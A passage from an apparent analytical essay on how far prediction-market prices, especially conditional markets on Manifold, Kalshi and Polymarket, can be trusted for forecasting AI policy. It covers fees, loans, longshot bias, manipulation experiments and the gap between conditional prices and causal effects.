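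Showing more decimal places would fix the rounding, and Manifold already shows one. Getting anyone to correct a small error is harder. One commenter imagined believing that Senator Mark Kelly would halve Harris's chances, so that his joint price should be 2% instead of 4%. To correct it, the commenter would have to pay 96 cents for NO shares worth 98 cents, then wait months for a return of about 2%. Few people would bother, so the price would stay at 4% and the conditional probability would stay twice as high as it should be.

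Real money and heavy trading don't necessarily help. Another commenter used prices on the betting exchange Betfair to calculate each 2016 presidential candidate's chance of winning if nominated. For candidates with less than about a 10% chance of the nomination, the results were scattered between 0 and 100%.

Both big American exchanges now sell joint contracts, called "combos", but they are not much use to planners yet. According to Polymarket's *How Combos Work*, a user requests a price and professional traders have 400 milliseconds to offer one. The quote is private, so a planner cannot look it up. Polymarket also charges its 0.05 fee rate on every combo, even one built from geopolitical events that carry no fee when traded separately.

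Almost nobody on Kalshi uses combos for policy questions. In *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really*, El Safy found that 99.89% of the events in a sample of 135,426 open combos from May 2026 were sports. El Safy also cites an estimate that bettors lose 14.7% of what they stake, or 10.2% before fees. If combo prices are about a tenth too high, dividing a combo's price by an accurate trigger price will give a conditional probability of about 45% when the true figure is 40%. Market makers might well add a larger margin to a pair of AI events, which they know less about than basketball.

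### Proposed repairs

Fees are the easiest cost to remove. In 2024, Manifold kept its share of them after a refund, but it now says that traders get their mana back. With a full refund and no other use for the mana, a trade has some expected profit even when the trigger is unlikely, but that profit may be tiny. If Whitmer had a 1% chance of joining the ticket, the M140 trade would have had an expected gain of M0.10, and almost any other use of the mana would have been better.

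Loans reduce the cost of tying up mana. Manifold's users can borrow 1% to 3% of the value of their positions each day without interest, so a trader whose bet is stuck in a conditional market gradually gets mana back to use elsewhere. However, loans on one market cannot exceed 5% of a trader's equity. The market must also have more than ten traders, which obscure questions may not, and count towards Manifold's rankings. Moderators may exclude a market from the rankings if it can never resolve, and *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example. A conditional market with a trigger that extreme could easily lose its loans.

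Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. If a trader borrowed her whole stake for a year to correct a price from 38% towards 44%, the expected profit on even her first share would not cover the interest unless the trigger was more than 73% likely. Manifold also tried paying users 5% a year on their open positions. Its *New financial system* (2026) reports that Manifold stopped, partly because users created fake markets to collect the interest.

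A more thorough fix replaces refunds with linked shares. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, proposes a single market with four kinds of share, one for each combination of trigger and outcome. Suppose an AI incident is 20% likely and, if it happens, a law is 40% likely to follow. The "incident and law" share then costs M0.08, the "incident, no law" share costs M0.12, and the two no-incident shares together cost M0.80.

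A trader can use these shares to build an ordinary conditional bet. She spends M32 on 40 pairs of no-incident shares and M8 on 100 "incident and law" shares. If there is no incident, she gets her M40 back. If there is an incident, she gets M100 if there is also a law and nothing otherwise.

The difference appears when she wants to leave early. Suppose the conditional price rises to 60% and she spends another M40 on the opposite bet. She now holds 80 complete sets of the four shares. One share in each set must pay M1, so she can exchange the sets immediately for M80, which is everything she put in. She also has shares left over that pay M20 if the incident happens, which she could sell for about M4. In a market with refunds, she could not safely spend her M20 profit until she knew whether the incident would happen.

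With linked shares, she can also give up the refund and buy only "incident and law". If she thinks a law would follow 55% of incidents, her M8 buys shares worth M11 on average, a return of 38%. Her expected return would be the same with a 2% trigger, but she would lose her stake about 99% of the time. She would have to be right about the probability of the incident as well as the law. If the incident's true probability were 1.4% instead of 2%, her expected profit would disappear.

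Bailey is also unsure whether it helps to show traders how unlikely a trigger is, since they may realize that correcting the price isn't worth their time. Manifold's users have tried the design in a few small experiments, and some found it hard to trade efficiently without special software. A simpler version would give ordinary yes/no markets a third share that pays out if the market resolves N/A. Manifold traders gave that a 5% chance of adoption by the end of 2025, and Manifold still uses refunds.

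Polymarket's *Build a market maker integration for pricing and executing Combos* describes a "Collateral Return" feature that releases money locked in overlapping combo positions before the events resolve. This makes joint contracts cheaper to supply, but it doesn't make their prices public.

Another proposal is to raise the stakes. Someone who subsidizes a conditional market gets the subsidy back if the trigger doesn't happen, so she can offer a larger one when the trigger is unlikely. If she is willing to lose M1,000 on average, she can put M50,000 into a market with a 2% trigger. Traders could then bet far more before moving the price, and the larger profits might justify doing research. But the return on each M1 would not change, so traders would need about fifty times as much mana to benefit.

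A platform could supply some of that mana when at most one of the triggers can happen. Harris could choose only one running mate, so a trader could have used the same M140 to back a bet on every candidate. But AI triggers such as a disaster and a treaty can both happen, so a trader who bet the same mana on both could end up owing more than she had.

Some advocates would get around this with a lottery. A platform would open 1,000 markets, draw one at random and cancel the rest, so traders could use the same funds in all of them. This seems to be only a proposal so far, and it would not help much with markets triggered by disasters, because sharing funds makes up only for the cancellations the lottery causes. If each market's trigger has a 2% chance of occurring, the market drawn will still end in a refund 98% of the time.

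### Triggers of 2%, 10% and 50%

The table applies these sums to a hypothetical conditional market that gives an AI law a 40% chance. In January 2026, a Manifold trader complained that changes to the loan system had forced them to raise their minimum edge for a bet from 1.8% to 4%. The table uses those figures as the lowest expected return for which anyone would trade, and assumes a full refund. The second and third columns show the probabilities traders could assign to the law without finding it worthwhile to move the price. The last column shows the probabilities consistent with a joint contract if its price and the trigger's price could each be wrong by one point.

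| Chance of the trigger | Beliefs that leave 40% alone (minimum return 1.8%) | Beliefs that leave 40% alone (minimum return 4%) | Range from a joint contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% to 41% | 35% to 43% | 37% to 43% |
| 10% | 29% to 47% | 16% to 56% | 27% to 56% |
| 2% | 0% to 76% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

If the trigger has a 50% chance of happening, as one party winning the next presidential election might, the price is nearly as informative as an ordinary market's. With a 10% trigger, perhaps a serious AI incident within a year or two, traders who demand a 4% return would leave a price of 40% alone even if they all thought the true figure was 20% or 55%. With a 2% trigger, such as a major catastrophe, they would leave that price alone whatever they believed. Someone certain that a law would follow the catastrophe would gain M1.50 on each M1 if it happened, but with a 2% chance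 of that, the expected return is only 3%.

Some prices on unlikely triggers will still be sensible, because people also trade for fun or, like the trader in the Harris market, out of annoyance. But someone who resets a price for those reasons may just copy the outcome's overall probability, as that trader did with Whitmer's 44%. A planner who sees a 40% chance of an AI law after a catastrophe should look up the ordinary market on the same law. If that market's price is also near 40%, the conditional price may contain no information about the catastrophe.

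## Long waits and prices near zero or one

Ordinary markets, with no trigger and no refund, are also less reliable for small probabilities. This affects anyone who looks up the chance of an AI disaster or divides the price of a joint contract by the price of its trigger. Both uses rely on prices of a few percent, which traders have little reason to correct.

### What a seller earns

Suppose an event trades at 3% and a trader knows that its true chance is 1%. To bet against it, she buys a NO share for 97 cents, which has a 99% chance of paying $1. Her expected profit is 2 cents, or 2.1% of her stake, however long the market takes to resolve. She could do better by leaving the money in a brokerage account, where some customers were earning 3.35% a year on idle cash in February 2026, according to Robinhood's *High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)*.

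| Wait | Yearly return from selling at 3% | Yearly return if the position also earns 3.5% interest | Price below which a 1% event is not worth selling, if cash earns 3.5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.1% | 5.6% | 4% |
| 3 years | 0.7% | 4.1% | 11% |
| 10 years | 0.2% | 3.7% | 30% |

The last column follows from the time value of money. At 3.5% a year, $1 in ten years is worth 71 cents today, so a NO share with a 99% chance of paying $1 then is worth about 70 cents. Selling YES therefore makes sense only at a price above 30 cents.

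Few prices get that high on an exchange, because every NO buyer needs a YES buyer, and nobody who thinks an event is 1% likely will pay 30 cents for it. On Manifold, the automated market maker can take the other side. So if a market on an unlikely event opens at 50%, its price stays too high until someone spends the mana to bring it down, even if no trader thinks the event is likely.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains that waiting pushes prices toward 50% because both sides pay their full stake at the start. At a price of 3%, the NO buyer ties up 97 cents to win 3 and the YES buyer ties up 3 cents to win 97, so the NO buyer bears nearly all the cost of waiting, which the two would share equally at a price of 50%.

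Traders may also want a much higher return than bank interest. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that a market on whether Jesus would return in 2025 attracted $3.3 million in bets. Neyman writes in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) that in June 2024 Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, when the true figure was more like 1%. Betting against them would have earned a fairly safe 16% a year. Neyman thinks traders passed this up because they wanted to keep their cash for other bets in an election year.

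### Interest and loans

When Kalshi started paying interest on open positions, at 4.05%, it told customers they would no longer have to choose between a trade and a savings account. That is roughly true at the current rate of 3.5%. If a position earns as much as cash does elsewhere, it is worth it in principle to sell even a slightly overpriced contract. But waiting ten years for a 2-cent profit adds only about 0.2% a year, and Kalshi's basic fee takes about a tenth of that profit.

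Polymarket says it pays its 4% reward "to keep long-term pricing accurate". As of March 2026, however, the reward covered only 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so someone betting against an AI disaster would have earned no reward while waiting.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that Manifold's free daily loans barely reduce the cost of waiting. Its example is a bet of M100 on a coin toss that settles in a week. For a trader who values mana 1% less for each day she waits, the delay costs M6.8 without loans and M6.6 with a daily loan of 1%. Daily interest of 1% would cut the cost to less than M0.1.

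A week is too short a test, though, because loans build up over time. Suppose a trader makes a fair M100 bet that settles in ten years, and she discounts the future at 3.5% a year. Without loans, the wait costs her M29. If Manifold lends her 1% of her remaining stake each day, she gets almost all of it back within a year, and the wait costs her about M1.

Loans would therefore nearly solve the problem if traders could borrow without limit. But in January 2026, Manifold capped a user's total loans at her net worth unless she paid for a higher limit. Once she reaches the cap, a loan on a ten-year market takes up credit she could have used on a market that resolves sooner. One trader complained that the cap "just pushes people to invest in short term markets".

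### Whether play money escapes the problem

Traders don't give up bank interest by holding mana, because they can't convert mana to cash. A commenter on *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities*, who founded a real-money prediction market in 2004, considered this one reason the mechanism works much better with a virtual currency.

But mana has one valuable use, which is making other bets. The Manifold trader who raised their minimum return to 4% had a net worth of about M121,000 and had been making about M4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year. Someone who could earn that on every bet would not bet against an event with a 1% chance in a market resolving a year away unless the price was above 29%. The trader saw a three-year market offering a return of more than 5% but could not invest in it, because they had only M200 in free mana left. Most users are less active and have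 worse alternatives, but active traders are the ones who correct prices.

Metaculus avoids the cost of waiting but gives forecasters little reason to be careful with small probabilities. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but enters 3% lowers their expected score by only about 1.3 points, from roughly 92.

### Overpriced long shots

Bets on unlikely events can also be overpriced when they resolve almost immediately. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias. Bets on unlikely events earn lower average returns than bets on likely ones, usually because bets on unlikely events are overpriced and bets on likely ones are underpriced.

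*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days of trading. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average after fees, while those above 50 cents earned a small profit. The error is much smaller when measured as a probability. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average before fees, but its price overstates the chance by only two percentage points.

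The bias fits a model in which traders' average belief is about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so they see a 1% event as 5.4% likely on average. Bürgi and colleagues also found some evidence that the bias weakened in 2025. Their regressions imply that the improvement was among high-priced contracts. A 95-cent YES contract was 2.8 cents too cheap in 2024 and 0.1 cents too cheap in early 2025, but a 5-cent one remained about 1.7 cents too expensive.

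The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how one weights the trades. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, though the margin of error includes zero. They lost 6% if each market counted equally, and gained 4% if each group of related markets counted once. Long shots tended to do worst in groups with many markets, which is a reason to be careful with questions that list many unlikely answers.

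In politics, both main methods found a clear bias. Bets on long shots lost 16% on average when markets were counted equally and 46% when weighted by money spent. For a 5-cent contract, those losses imply a true chance of about 4% and 3%, respectively. Heavy trading did not remove the bias. Across all topics, bets on long shots lost 29% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the rest.

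### Politics and long horizons

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which found political prices too close to 50%, also shows how this error varies with the time left until a market closes. It measures the error with a slope, the power to which a price's odds must be raised to get the true odds, so prices are right when the slope is 1. If the slope is 2, a price of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) corresponds to a true probability of about 6% (odds of 1 to 16).

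For political markets more than a month from closing, the slope was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket. A planner would draw very different conclusions from the two:

| Political price, over a month before closing | True chance implied by Kalshi's slope | True chance implied by Polymarket's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 20% | 8% | 18% |
| 30% | 19% | 29% |
| 40% | 33% | 39% |

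(These conversions leave out a separate correction for a general lean towards yes or no, which averages close to zero in Kalshi's political markets. The main analysis also excludes prices below 5% and above 95%.)

The political bias appeared on both exchanges, with average slopes of 1.61 on Kalshi and 1.45 on Polymarket. The effect of a long horizon is less consistent. Across all topics on Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before. Among Kalshi's political contracts that traded at every stage, the slope also rose, from 1.34 to 1.63, so which contracts stay open longest does not fully explain the pattern. On Polymarket, sports prices were also worse further from closing, but the political slope fell from 1.67 to 1.08 once closing was more than a month away.

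Applying Kalshi's correction mechanically to a market on an AI law would be a mistake. Most of the political categories in the paper concern elections. The paper's contracts on the Trump administration, probably the closest match to AI governance, had slopes from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left until resolution. At a slope of 0.54, prices are too extreme, and a 10% price implies a true chance of 23%.

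### Winnings after a catastrophe

A bet on a disaster pays out in a world where the winnings may be worth less. Write q for the probability of the disaster, and v for the value of M1 after it, compared with M1 in a normal world. A YES buyer gains v × (1 − m) if the disaster happens and loses m if it does not, so she breaks even at

m = q × v / (q × v + 1 − q).

If a disaster is 10% likely and would wipe out four-fifths of mana's value, the price should be about 2%. If the disaster would leave nobody to collect, the price should be zero. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* cites markets on human extinction from AI as visible failures for this reason. A trader could still buy at 2% and hope to sell at 4%, but the next buyer would be getting a share that can never pay out.

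With real money, the error can also go the other way. After a disaster that leaves people poor but banks and exchanges still running, an extra dollar may be worth more than before. People would then overpay for YES shares as insurance. If a dollar were worth twice as much after the disaster, a 10% chance would trade at 18%. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* suggested that for existential questions the real issue is who absorbs society's risk for everyone else. Mana can't buy food or shelter, so this demand for insurance shouldn't affect Manifold much.

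If a conditional market's trigger is a disaster, traders on both sides are paid after the disaster, when mana is worth less. The expected profit is then q × v × (p − m), where q is the chance of the disaster, v is the share of its value that mana keeps, p is the chance of the outcome given the disaster, and m is the market price. The break-even price is still p, so the loss of value only weakens the incentive to correct errors. A 10% trigger after which mana keeps a fifth of its value gives traders the same incentive as a 2% trigger after which mana keeps all of it.

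The conditional price is biased if the value of winnings depends on the outcome. Governments may be more likely to pass an AI law after a disaster that leaves them working normally. Suppose the true chance of a law is 40%, and mana is worth half as much after a disaster if no law passes. The break-even price is then 57%. For an outcome that goes with collapse, such as a second AI disaster, a 40% chance gives a price of 25% if mana is worth half as much when the outcome happens. Conditional prices therefore overstate the chance of outcomes that go with recovery and understate the chance of those that go with further damage.

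This effect doesn't matter for a trigger of $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths, and probably doesn't for 5,000 deaths, because Manifold would be running as usual the next day. It becomes serious when a disaster would disrupt daily life across whole countries, or when traders doubt that the platform would survive to pay them.

### Which prices to read at face value

For events within about three years, a planner can take a price between roughly 30% and 70% at face value, give or take ten points, provided people are trading in the market. If money earns 3.5% a year elsewhere, an event three years away with a true chance of 30% can trade anywhere between 27% and 37%. The calibration slope for Kalshi's long-range political markets would imply that an event priced at 30% has a 19% chance. In a conditional market, an unlikely trigger further narrows the range of prices that a planner can take at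 face value.

The true chance is probably lower than a price between 10% and 30%, perhaps by half, and the reverse is true of a price between 70% and 90%. A price below 10% shows little more than that traders consider the event unlikely. One way to check such a price is to compare it with the price of something nearly impossible on the same site with the same closing date. Another commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* proposed a market certain to resolve NO, whose price would mostly reflect the cost of waiting. If such a market trades at 3%, a 4% price for an AI disaster is barely distinguishable from it.

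For a question that closes in ten years, no price range is reliable unless traders earn interest or can borrow freely against their positions. Even if the true chance is 1%, a price of 30% may be too low to make selling worthwhile.

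## Few traders, hopeful traders and deliberate price pushing

On Manifold, one person with a few mana can set the price of a market that nobody else is watching. Even a market with dozens of traders can be wrong if most of them want the same outcome, or if they trust a price that someone has pushed.

### How one trade moves a price

Manifold matches a trade against other users' standing offers first, and then against its automated market maker. In a market that opened at 50%, the market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares, and the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total. Each trade must leave the product of the two share counts unchanged. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) gives the full formula.

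Suppose the pool holds 50 YES and 50 NO shares, matching the M50 that creators put in by default according to an older Manifold help page, *What is the liquidity pool?* A trader spends M11.2 on YES. The market maker turns her mana into 11.2 YES and 11.2 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 61.2 of each. It then gives her 20.4 YES shares, leaving 40.8 in the pool, so that the product of the two share counts returns to 2,500. NO shares now make up 61.2 of the 102 shares in the pool, so the price of YES is 60%.

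She has moved the price ten points for about 11 cents, at the early-2024 rate of M100 to the dollar. If the true chance is 50%, her shares are worth M10.2 on average, so she expects to lose only M1. (With L shares of each kind in the pool, moving a 50% price up to P costs L × (√(P/(1 − P)) − 1). The same sum works for a push downwards, and it agrees with a beginners' guide, *Move the Market Safely in 3 Simple Steps*, in which a bet taking a new market down to 33% uses M21.)

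The pool grows as people join. In its guidance for creators, Manifold promises M20 of extra liquidity for each of the first 50 traders and M5 for each one after that. With 50 traders, the same ten-point push would take roughly M240. But according to Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, even M100,000 of earlier trades does not directly make the price harder to move, because the holders of those shares have already been matched with each other. The same page excludes multiple-choice markets from the automatic additions, and the guidance lets moderators withhold them from questions that can never resolve, such as whether AI will kill everyone.

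Pushing a long shot up is much cheaper than pushing it back down. If the price in the small pool has fallen to 5%, raising it to 15% takes about M10. Returning it to 5% takes about M99, because NO shares are expensive when the probability is low. A trader who knows that 5% is right would make about M4 by correcting the price, a return of 4%. In a conditional market whose condition has a 10% chance of being met, her expected return would be 0.4%, so hardly anyone would bother to correct the price.

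Most Manifold markets open at an uninformative 50%, and a little trading quickly improves on that. Chen and colleagues tested their corrections on markets about outside events, all created since the start of 2025. One day after opening, prices in these markets had a Brier score of 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the base rate. Final prices scored 0.06, though some of that improvement came from news that had nearly settled the question.

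### Random trades on 817 markets

Economists had mostly believed that other traders would quickly undo a deliberate price push. In the best-known experiment, an economist placed large bets at racetracks and then cancelled them, and the bets had no visible effect on the odds after about 20 minutes. But regular bettors probably agree fairly well on what a horse's odds should be, and a race is over within the hour. Rasooly and Rozzi tested the belief on Manifold, where traders agree less and markets run longer.

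Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought YES in one group until the price rose five points, bought NO in another until it fell five points, and left the third alone. Many of the markets were about AI, and the average one had 27 traders. The table shows the remaining price gap between the two pushed groups, adjusted for small differences in their starting prices.

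| Time since the push | Gap between the groups (points) | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |
| 60 days, unresolved markets only | 5.9 | 41% |

Two months after someone pushed a price by five points, it was still about three points off. That is a small error for a planner, and smaller than several described earlier. But it came from a single trade in each market, and a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly. Rasooly and Rozzi also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, where a push would probably last longer.

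The prices did not return all the way, perhaps because some traders took the new price as evidence and because nobody was looking at many of the markets. Even attentive traders may not push a price all the way back. In a simulation with 11 cautious traders, each with M100 and a fixed opinion, the price went only about 40% of the way back because the traders did not want to risk enough of their mana to move it the rest of the way.

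Some kinds of market recovered much better than others:

| Share of the push undone after a week | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the 24 hours before the push | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and the difference for total volume could easily be chance. These comparisons are between different markets, so they don't establish what caused the recovery. Still, they suggest that a planner learns more from the date of the last few trades than from a large total volume. The Metaculus result makes sense too, because a trader who can look up another forecast has less need to trust the market's current price.

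Using real money did not obviously help prices recover. When Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices in 110 of them by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The prices again recovered only partly over the following six days. Recovery looked faster than in the play-money markets overall, but among markets with recent trading it was slightly weaker, at 43%. The sample is too small to tell which comparison is right.

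### Markets on people's own goals

Prices can be wrong even when nobody pushes them on purpose. Chen and colleagues found that markets on users' own futures were overpriced by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The 4.4-point average understates the problem because many final prices were close to 0 or 100%. Among markets with final prices between 20% and 80%, the overpricing was 9.4 points for users' own futures and 1.2 points for outside events.

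The overpricing appeared within a day of the markets opening and was largest a week before they closed. During that first day, other users moved prices on outside events down by an average of 4.5 points, from 50% towards the rate at which such events happen. They moved prices on people's goals down by only 0.8 points, although fewer than half of the goals came true. They moved prices down by 6.4 points in markets on whether the creator would suffer a misfortune, such as falling ill or breaking a streak, and those markets did not end up overpriced.

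The correction came late, and much of it came from the person whose goal it was. Their trades supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, nearly half of it on the last day. In markets on outside events, creators supplied 9%. People who had dealt with the person on Manifold before did no better than strangers, which makes it less likely that friends were just being kind. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether traders wanted the person to succeed or had no information beyond a stated plan.

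Markets on plans announced by governments and AI companies may be overpriced in the same way as markets on traders' own plans, but the data give reasons to doubt this. If a minister promises to introduce an AI bill by June, she knows how far the draft has got, while traders mostly know what she has promised, so the price may stay too high until shortly before the deadline. However, the markets on outside events were nearly calibrated as a group, and they included technology releases, many of which must have been companies' announced plans. A bill also has opponents, reporters following it and a record of similar bills that failed, while a stranger's thesis draft has none of these. Subtracting 4 or 9 points from every market on an announced plan would therefore be a mistake. It is more sensible to check how often that government or company has met its earlier deadlines, which is the information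 Manifold's traders failed to use for each other.

### Who trades on AI questions

Manifold's users are an unusual group. An informal survey cited by Rasooly and Rozzi found that they are mostly American, heavily male and strongly Democratic-leaning, and that most are at least interested in the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. plasmabloggin also saw the movement's influence in the answers from about 150 users reported in *Survey Results Pt. 4*. Nine respondents expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them, one more than expected heaven or hell. Users chose whether to answer both surveys, so the figures are rough.

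People who enjoy forecasting AI seem to be an even narrower group. The respondents to a 2025 survey on AI progress were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and saw a high risk of catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Similar people may well be trading in markets on AI laws, though this was a survey and not a market.

In Crane and Strumpf's model, an unrepresentative crowd biases the price only if the overrepresented group also has different beliefs, because the bias is the skew in money towards that group multiplied by the difference between its beliefs and everyone else's. Suppose traders who worry about AI think a law would follow a serious incident 50% of the time, and other traders think 35%. If each group had half the mana, the price would be about 42%. If the worried traders had 80% of it, the price would be 47%. The higher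 price would be an error only if the worried traders were wrong.

Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30, so critics said they would overprice Trump. But most of the money came from areas that voted heavily for Harris, and the most active traders did not bet along with their neighbors. This is less reassuring for Manifold, where profit is in mana and the heaviest traders belong to the same community as everyone else. Comparing traders with one another also can't detect a belief that nearly all of them share. A crowd's composition can matter a lot, as when the two play-money crowds disagreed widely about control of the Senate in 2022.

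Nobody seems to have tested whether concern about AI shifts prices on AI governance, and it isn't obvious which way it would shift them. A worried trader might expect more disasters but also expect governments to respond badly. The case for an effect is clearest in markets on human extinction, where holders of YES shares can never collect. A comment on *AI doom markets*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls such markets "mana-weighted polls". That description is fair, because their prices reflect what people with a lot of mana want to say.

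### Automated traders

In Chen and colleagues' markets, trading programs made between 17% and 20% of the purchases by traders other than the market's creator. In markets on outside events, human traders moved prices 34 points towards the right answer on average, while programs had almost no net effect. In markets on personal goals, programs moved prices 1.5 points away from the right answer. One possible reason is that some programs bet against any sudden price move, whether an informed trader or a manipulator caused it.

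Traders built on language models could do better. In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to the true value. But those models had accurate information about that value, and nobody has such information about what Congress would do after an AI disaster. When information is poor, the models may all be wrong together. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents traded on 50 questions and were all right or all wrong far more often than independent traders would have been. A Manifold market with ten automated traders may therefore contain very few independent opinions, even if trading is active. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the average of their ten forecasts would be about as reliable as the average of two independent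 ones.

### What goes wrong with real money

Real money gives traders a reason to do research, but also to trade on secret information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts. About 3% of the accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth, and the study identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

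Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insiders are bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants an accurate price. That is true, but insiders often trade too late to help a planner. In the hours before Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024, six new accounts bought shares for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million. A price that becomes accurate only hours before an event is useless for a decision made months earlier. Insiders also know little that would help them trade in a conditional market on a disaster, because nobody in government has yet decided what to do after an event that hasn't happened. A market on whether an AI company will pause is different, since the company's staff may already know.

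Informed trading does not always come with greater accuracy either. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, finds larger forecasting errors in markets with more "toxic" order flow, a sign that some traders know more than the people they trade with. Perhaps hard questions attract informed traders. The paper also finds smaller errors in markets with a wide gap between buy and sell offers, and suggests that these niche markets attract specialists. If so, a market with few traders can be accurate when those few know the subject.

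It can be hard to tell whether a rich trader is manipulating a market. In October 2024, about $30 million in bets on Trump moved Polymarket's price, and the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that this was probably manipulation. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Rasooly and Rozzi could not afford to test price pushing in a very large market, but they suspect that a push there would last longer than one on Manifold, because undoing it would cost more and other traders would take such an expensive bet seriously.

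Some people change the result instead of the price. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which was settled using a research institute's map. Shortly before the deadline, the map changed to show the town as captured. The market paid out on YES, the change disappeared, and the institute fired a staff member. The chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase ended an investor call by reading out words that people had bet he might say, and later called it trolling. Low stakes remove most of the motive for fraud like the map change, but not the motive for jokes or publicity, which is also the most likely reason to push a conditional price on AI policy. Someone who wants to cite a market showing that a law would follow a disaster can push the price up as cheaply as someone pushed Gretchen Whitmer's to 44%.

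### When manipulators help

According to a well-known argument, manipulators make markets more accurate. A manipulator who pushes a price away from the truth gives other people a chance to profit, so informed traders have more reason to trade, and some will do research they would otherwise have skipped. The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea made this argument in their 2009 paper *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*.

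The argument needs traders who notice the push, have a good independent idea of the right price and are willing to bet on it. They also have to be fairly sure that they are facing a manipulator and not an insider. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet took one candidate on Polymarket from 4% to 73%. Anyone who "corrected" that price lost money, because the candidate won. (The bettor had apparently found a draft of the announcement on the prize's website.)

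The profit from correcting a price also has to be worth the trader's effort. In the small pool described above, a manipulator who moves a price from 50% to 60% loses M1 on average, and a trader who moves it back can expect to gain only that M1. If the market is conditional on a trigger with a 10% chance of happening, the expected gain and loss both fall to M0.10, so the manipulator can afford to push the price again whenever someone moves it back.

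## Why a conditional price is not the effect of a policy

Even an accurate conditional price can lead a planner to the wrong decision. Traders estimate P(outcome | trigger), the probability of the outcome in cases where the trigger happens. The planner needs to know how much adopting the policy would change the outcome, which depends on P(outcome | do(trigger)), where "do" means that somebody makes the trigger happen, whatever the circumstances.

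### A helpful law that looks harmful

Suppose advanced AI will turn out to be either a severe danger or a mild one, with equal chance. Legislators respond to danger as it becomes visible, so they pass a safety law in 60% of the severe worlds and 10% of the mild ones. Without the law, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% in a severe world and 2% in a mild one. The law cuts both figures by a quarter, to 15% and 1.5%. In 4,000 imagined worlds, the results would be:

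| | Severe worlds | Mild worlds | Catastrophes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 1,200 | 200 | 180 + 3 = 183 | 13.1% |
| No law | 800 | 1,800 | 160 + 36 = 196 | 7.5% |

If legislators passed the law in all 4,000 worlds, the chance of a catastrophe would be 8.25%, compared with 11% if they never passed it. Yet accurate conditional market prices would put the chance at about 13% with the law and 7.5% without it. A planner who took that gap for the law's effect would wrongly conclude that the law makes a catastrophe much more likely.

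The law looks harmful because six in seven of the worlds where it passes are severe, compared with fewer than one in three of the worlds where it doesn't. The price with the law would be lower than the price without it only if the law cut the risk by more than 57%.

Traders have no reason to correct either price. Anyone who sold "catastrophe, given the law" at 8.25% would lose money on average. The 13% figure is the right estimate of the risk for a planner who knows only that the law has passed, but not for a legislator deciding how to vote.

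Many conditional questions about AI governance are about the chance of a law after a disaster. If a law has a 26% chance overall and a 40% chance after a serious incident, the 14-point gap is not the effect of the incident, because serious incidents are more likely when companies are deploying AI quickly, and quick deployment might lead to a law even without an incident. A planner preparing for the aftermath of an incident can ignore this distinction, because she isn't choosing whether to have one. But it matters to someone who wonders whether a staged demonstration of AI's dangers would have the same political effect as a real incident.

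### What experts inferred from a warning shot

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of AI risk, produced a similar puzzle without using a market. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate forecasts. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their minds. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise terms.

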